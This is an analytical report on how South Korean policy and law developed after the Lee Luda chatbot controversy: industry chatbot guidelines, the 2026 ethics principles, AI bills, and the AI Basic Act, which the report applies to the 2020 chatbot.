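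By May 2023, the ministry was continuing measures from 2021, but its official reason for them had shifted from Lee Luda to generative AI. The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Holds Meeting to Ensure AI Ethics* reported that an MSIT vice minister held a meeting that month about AI ethics and trust in response to the spread of ChatGPT and similar systems. A later government plan, which the OECD lists under the English title *Strategy to Realize Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also begins with generative AI.

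### The industry's chatbot guidelines

In October 2022, KISO, the internet industry's self-regulation body, began drafting ethics guidelines for chatbots. The committee responsible included Scatter Lab, the large platforms Naver and Kakao, and two other chatbot companies, SimSimi and Tunib. KISO adopted the guidelines on 21 August 2023 and announced them two weeks later. Its press release mentions Lee Luda only as Scatter Lab's current service, without mentioning the scandal, and describes ChatGPT as the recent advance.

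The guidelines have five principles: human dignity and rights, privacy and security, diversity, transparency, and responsibility. Under the guidelines, developers should reduce bias as far as technically feasible and prevent inappropriate language. They should normally tell users that they are talking to a chatbot, except where concealment works better, as it may in counselling or in calming dementia patients. They should also warn users that what they type may be used as training data.

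KISO's rules on abuse are closest to the Lee Luda case. Under them, developers should try to ensure that people treat a chatbot respectfully as a conversation partner, for instance with warnings or temporary blocks for verbal abuse. Operators may use these measures and, if they have no alternative, suspend the service. Users should speak appropriately and avoid sharing other people's conversations without consent. The ministries had named users' harassment of Lee Luda as part of the problem in 2021, and with these rules the industry proposed a practical response.

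On privacy, KISO asked for much less than the PIPC. It asked developers to treat personal data protection as important, secure their databases and prepare for leaks. Its guidelines have no specific rule about reusing conversations from another app, which Scatter Lab had been fined for. PIPA already governed such reuse, but the guidelines do not make that clear. KISO also warned that public regulation based only on chatbots' harms could keep people from benefiting from them, a position close to MSIT's preference for self-regulation.

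### The ethics principles of August 2026

The government replaced the 2020 ethics standards on 21 August 2026. The 2020 standards predated the AI Basic Act. The new principles, also issued jointly by the relevant ministries (관계부처 합동), are based on Article 27 of that law but are still not legally binding.

They keep two of the three earlier values, human dignity and the public good of society, and replace the third, the use of technology for its proper purpose, with the sustainability of humanity. The ten requirements have become seven principles: human-centredness, privacy, fairness and inclusiveness, accountability, safety, reliability and transparency. Data management, the old requirement closest to how Scatter Lab built its chatbot, is no longer listed separately. Digital Today reported that the May 2026 draft listed the trustworthiness of technology as the third value and had only six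 principles, including sustainability.

A longer commentary assigns tasks to AI suppliers, to users, and to government and society. Money Today's *Government finalizes AI ethics principles* (2026) highlights the greater responsibility of users, who should not accept results uncritically or depend too heavily on AI. The reasons officials gave for beginning the revision in December 2025 had little to do with Lee Luda: generative AI, surveillance at work, job losses, copyright, and the use of AI in hiring. They received 153 opinions from industry, civic groups, academics and the public.

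The principles do not mention Lee Luda, but some of the commentary would fit the case. Under it, suppliers should process personal data only for a defined purpose and check whether their systems encourage hatred or prejudice. Users should not enter other people's private conversations into an AI system in a way that violates their privacy. Users of Scatter Lab's Science of Love app had done much the same when they submitted chats with their partners, as the app was designed for them to do. By 2026, however, people were pasting messages into general-purpose chatbots every day, so officials had reason to write the rule for users regardless of the Lee Luda case.

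## The legislative record, from the first AI bills to the AI Basic Act

The ministries could encourage companies with strategies and ethics principles, but only the National Assembly could bind them by law. It passed a general AI law in December 2024, almost four years after the Lee Luda controversy. Park and colleagues count the controversy among three turning points in South Korean AI governance, along with a 2007 draft charter on robot ethics and the 2016 victory of the AlphaGo program over the Go champion Lee Sedol. In their view, the case increased doubts about self-regulation, and those doubts led to stricter bills.

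Scholars made that judgement in retrospect, and they do not quote any lawmaker who gave Lee Luda as a reason for a bill. Searches found no National Assembly document that names the chatbot, but they did not cover the Assembly's bill database, committee review reports or minutes, where lawmakers would be most likely to mention it. The lack of a citation therefore proves little, and the dates and contents of the bills are a better guide to the chatbot's influence.

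### The seven bills of the 21st National Assembly

In February 2023 a subcommittee of the Assembly's science committee approved a bill that merged seven earlier ones. *인공지능의 FATE(공정성･책임성･투명성･윤리의식)를 위한 입법 논의 동향과 시사점* (박, 2023), a paper for the National Assembly Research Service, lists the sponsors, and Park and colleagues give the dates.

| Sponsor | Date | Subject of the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Lee Sang-min | 13 July 2020 | AI research, industrial promotion and ethical responsibility |
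| Yang Hyang-ja | 3 September 2020 | Fostering the AI industry |
| Min Hyung-bae | 29 October 2020 | AI technology |
| Jung Pil-mo | 1 July 2021 | Fostering AI and building trust |
| Lee Yong-bin | 19 July 2021 | AI in general |
| Yoon Young-chan | 24 November 2021 | Algorithms and AI |
| Yoon Doo-hyun | 2022 | Fostering the AI industry and securing trust |

Three of the seven bills were introduced before the chatbot launched. Lawmakers were therefore already considering a general AI law, although the ministries had not proposed one in their December 2020 roadmap. The later bills deal more with trust and risk, but Lee Sang-min had put "ethical responsibility" in a bill's title five months before the launch.

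Jung Pil-mo filed the first of the later bills seven weeks after the 2021 trustworthy AI strategy. Many of its provisions appear in BSA's *Act on Creating Foundation for Trust and Fostering Artificial Intelligence* (2021), comments from a trade association whose members include Microsoft and IBM. Jung wanted to regulate "AI used in special areas", meaning AI that could endanger life or health or harm human dignity. The Korean wording BSA quotes gives the spread of unfair discrimination and prejudice as an example of harm to dignity. One of the special areas covered online service providers, so a chatbot that insulted minorities might well have fallen under the bill's rules.

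The bill would have required companies to report their safety measures to MSIT before developing or distributing such a system. It would also have required anyone using the system to explain its decisions on request and, in some areas, a person to make the final decision. None of the other six bills is known to have come as close to the Lee Luda problem. But the ministries had already listed algorithmic discrimination in the roadmap, so Jung could have taken the idea from there.

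BSA supported the bill's aims but objected to its scope. It said that payroll software would count as special-area AI merely because a hospital used it, and that an internet provider could no longer let AI choose the best route for traffic. BSA also argued that nobody could objectively measure harm to "the good of the whole community", that advance reporting would in effect require MSIT to approve every such product, and that a company selling a general-purpose tool would often not know how its customers would use it.

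The next two bills took opposite approaches. Nearly three-quarters of Lee Yong-bin's bill dealt with the development and use of AI. It required developers only to "endeavor" to make their systems trustworthy, with no penalty if they didn't. Yoon Young-chan's bill, four months later, included binding duties for companies, rights for users and a special committee for "high-risk AI". Park and colleagues attribute the contrast to diverging views after the Lee Luda controversy.

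The Lee Luda case may have pushed Yoon Young-chan towards stricter rules, but it had little effect on which systems those rules covered. His bill had seven high-risk categories, none of which fits casual conversation. They were AI related to human life, biometric identification, infrastructure, hiring, essential services such as emergency response and loans, criminal investigation, and immigration. Most correspond to categories in the EU's AI bill of April 2021.

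### The fight over "permit first, regulate later"

Yoon Doo-hyun's 2022 bill kept the high-risk category but cut operators' obligations down to notifying people. It also made "preferential permission and ex-post regulation" a basic principle, so companies could normally release a new AI product and the government would deal with any harm afterwards. Lawmakers took the wording from a 2018 amendment to the general law on administrative regulation and kept it in the merged bill of February 2023.

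Civic groups strongly opposed this principle. In May 2021, 120 organisations had called for AI laws that would guarantee human rights, safety and democracy, and a promise to regulate later did little to meet that demand. Industry also objected to the bill, but because of its requirements for high-risk AI. Park and colleagues list the National Human Rights Commission as another critic of a policy that tried to prevent AI risks while tolerating them.

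The Lee Luda case partly supports each side. Scatter Lab withdrew the chatbot within three weeks, and the PIPC applied an existing law to it within months, as supporters of later regulation would hope. But by then the company had already used the private messages, and the hateful remarks led to no penalty, because later regulation works only if a law covers the harm when it happens.

While the merged bill was stuck, other lawmakers proposed tougher rules. One 2023 bill imposed wide-ranging duties on companies, backed by civil penalties. Another introduced criminal penalties for developing or using prohibited AI but still included the "permit first" principle. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill on Artificial Intelligence Liability* (2023) translates a liability bill filed in February 2023, whose stated reasons begin with the spread of AI through transport and healthcare and with competition among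 the EU, the United States and China.

The merged bill lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024. According to Asia Economy's *AI Basic Act and Dangun Law Repeal Bills Also Fail*, only one of the seven sponsors, Min Hyung-bae, won a seat in the next Assembly. Some businesses preferred legal certainty to further delay, and an industry representative complained that companies might launch products and then have to shut them down when rules arrived.

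### From new bills to the AI Basic Act

Members of the 22nd Assembly began filing AI bills again almost at once. Hwawoo counted six by August 2024 and ten by October. Jo In-cheol filed one in June because of inadequate support for the industry, inadequate regulation and civic groups' worries about the lack of safety measures, according to Asia Economy's *Laying the Foundation for the Advancement of South Korea's AI Industry*. Kwon Chil-seung, a former minister for small businesses and start-ups, stressed support for young companies. Asia Economy's *Kwon Chil-seung, Democratic Party Lawmaker Who Proposed the 'AI Basic Act'* begins its account of the previous Assembly's failure with the surge of interest after ChatGPT.

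Lee Hae-min, a former Google employee, proposed the term "high-impact AI", which replaced "high-risk AI". Asia Economy's *Rep. Lee Haemin, who proposed 'High-Impact AI', says "Regulation must be practical"* reports that Lee wanted protection for "affected parties" as well as users. For example, an employer's AI screening affects job applicants who do not use the system themselves. The same could be true of the people whose messages Scatter Lab put in its response database, although Lee is not known to have made that comparison.

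The bill passed the science committee with support from both main parties. When the Judiciary Committee approved it on 17 December, members still disagreed about its scope and copyright in training data, and some objected to MSIT's new power to investigate companies. The ministry replied that follow-up laws could settle the remaining issues, according to Asia Economy's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*. The full Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026.

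Lawmakers left the "permit first" principle out of the final law but kept its emphasis on growth. Yang's *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (2025) describes the Act as a mixture of European and American approaches that leans towards industrial promotion. *통합적 접근의 명암* (Kim and Omaar, 2025), an analysis for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, praised the industrial measures but argued that the rules on labelling and high-impact AI would create paperwork without making companies more accountable.

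### The indirect route through the 2021 strategy

The case could have influenced the Act indirectly, even if no lawmaker cited it. The ministries used Lee Luda to argue for their 2021 strategy, which included plans for a legal duty to tell people about high-risk AI. The Act contains such a duty for high-impact AI. It also gives a legal basis to the strategy's ethics principles, support for voluntary certification, and impact assessments. Jung's bill shares a phrase with the Act's Korean title, "creating a foundation for trust".

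This path of influence is plausible, and Lee Luda probably helped put trust on the government's agenda. But the step from the chatbot to the duty is the weakest, because the ministries had modelled the duty on European law.

The European influence on the high-impact list is even clearer. Like Yoon Young-chan's bill, the Act defines the category by serious effects on life, physical safety and basic rights, and it covers many of the same fields. When MSIT announced the law's passage, it cited the EU's AI Act, a US executive order and the need for national competitiveness.

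ChatGPT led to the part of the Act that matters most for chatbots, the requirement that companies give notice when a service uses generative AI. The 2021 strategy had planned notice only for high-risk AI. Shin & Kim wrote in June 2023 that ChatGPT had made the debate over AI legislation more active. 박's paper also begins with ChatGPT, and illustrates the risks of AI with Amazon's hiring software, London police software, voice-cloning fraud and a fake picture of a fire at the Pentagon. It does not mention Lee Luda, although a South Korean scandal would have suited a paper for South Korean legislators, so the controversy was evidently no longer an essential example two and a half years later.

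Deepfakes were also a concern before the chatbot existed. In June 2020 the Human Rights Commission urged lawmakers to add human rights protections to an AI industry bill. Park reported in *Human Rights Commission Urges Inclusion of Human Rights Protection in AI Legislation* that the commission warned of discrimination, surveillance and deepfake pornography. Lee Luda is a poor explanation for the Act's specific rule on labelling realistic fake sounds, images and video.

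More of the Act deals with industrial policy than with any of these risks. In the current version, the chapter on technology and industry has 17 articles and the chapter on ethics and trust has 10 (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026). After the vote, Asia Economy's *Jo Incheol* explained the law in terms of global competition for new sources of growth.

### Applying the AI Basic Act to the 2020 chatbot

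If Scatter Lab launched the original Lee Luda under current law, the first provision to check would be Article 31 of the AI Basic Act. It requires a company to tell users in advance if its product uses high-impact or generative AI, and to label generative AI's output. The Act defines generative AI as a system that produces text, images or other output by imitating the structure and characteristics of its input data.

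The duty clearly covers the second version of the chatbot, from 2022, which composes its own replies. The 2020 version selected its replies from sentences that people had already written, so Scatter Lab could argue that it was not generative, though MSIT might disagree. In either case, the company could comply by displaying a short notice, and it had already advertised Lee Luda as an "AI friend".

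The heavier duties apply only if the chatbot counts as high-impact AI. The Act names ten areas, including energy, drinking water, healthcare, medical devices, nuclear facilities, hiring and loans, and transport. The list in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* ends with public services and the assessment of school pupils, and the government can add other areas by presidential decree. A companion chatbot fits none of the ten. If the government added such chatbots, Scatter Lab would need a risk management plan, human supervision, measures to protect users and a way to explain, among other things, what data it had trained the system on. That last duty could have exposed the use of private messages before Lee Luda's launch.

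Article 32 contains separate safety duties, but only for systems trained with very large amounts of computation. The threshold is 10²⁶ operations. Lee Luda used a version of BERT, a type of language model that Google introduced in 2018, and a rough calculation shows how far below the threshold it was. Researchers commonly estimate training computation as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, or word fragments. Assume that Scatter Lab's model had 340 million parameters, like the larger of Google's original BERT models, and that each of the 9.4 billion messages contained ten tokens:

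6 × 340 million × 94 billion ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations

That is for one pass through the messages, and the threshold is about 500,000 times higher. Even a hundred passes would leave the model far below it.

| Harm in the Lee Luda case | AI Basic Act | Other law |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful remarks about minorities | Voluntary ethics principles only | No penalty in 2021 |
| Users' sexual harassment of the chatbot | No rule | No penalty in 2021 |
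| Reuse of private messages without valid consent | No specific rule | PIPA |
| Exposure of messages to strangers | No specific rule | PIPA |
| Release of identifying details on GitHub | No specific rule | PIPA |
| Collection of young children's data without a guardian's consent | No specific rule | PIPA |

The Act's penalties would add little. A company that fails to give notice faces a fine of up to 30 million won, less than a third of what Scatter Lab paid under PIPA. Before the law took effect, MSIT said it would not impose fines for at least a year. The ministry can order a company to stop or correct breaches of the labelling, safety and high-impact rules, but a chatbot's insults do not in themselves breach any of these rules.

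Under the new law, the Lee Luda case would thus be handled much as it was in 2021. The PIPC would still deal with the private messages, and public pressure would still be the main remedy for the hateful remarks. This suggests that lawmakers did not write the Act mainly to prevent another Lee Luda.

### The amendments and bills of 2026

Lawmakers have since added more industrial measures. An amendment promulgated on 20 January 2026, two days before the Act took effect, introduced support for the cost of using AI products and provisions on AI research institutes. All three added articles are in the chapter on technology and industry. A separate bill from the same month would promote AI data centres. 경기도의회 (2026), a legislative bulletin from the Gyeonggi provincial council, gives the bill's rationale as industrial competitiveness and national security.

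Chatbots became a legislative subject of their own for a different reason, concern about users' emotional reliance on them. In December 2025 the National Assembly Research Service warned that South Korea had insufficient protection against emotional dependency on conversational AI, according to MLex's *South Korea lacks adequate controls for AI chat services, report says* (2025). In June 2026 Jo In-cheol introduced two bills to protect children and teenagers. He based his case for them on young people's use of chatbots for company and emotional support, according to Herald Business' *'Our Children's AI Safety Package Act' introduced in National Assembly*. A child welfare organisation had found that 94.4% of the young people it surveyed used generative AI chatbots and that 49.5% felt AI understood them.

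Jo's first bill would amend the AI Basic Act to classify children and teenagers as a vulnerable group that the government must consider in its national AI plan. The second would amend the law on information networks to require chatbot providers to verify users' ages, obtain a guardian's consent for minors, limit use on request and supply records of conversations. Providers would also need a system for reporting and removing content related to suicide, self-harm, drug abuse and sexual exploitation.

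Age checks would have addressed one of Scatter Lab's failures. But Herald Business reports no reference to the case, and Jo was concerned about how conversations affect children, whereas the PIPC had punished Scatter Lab for collecting their data. The reported provisions also do not address chatbots that insult minorities.
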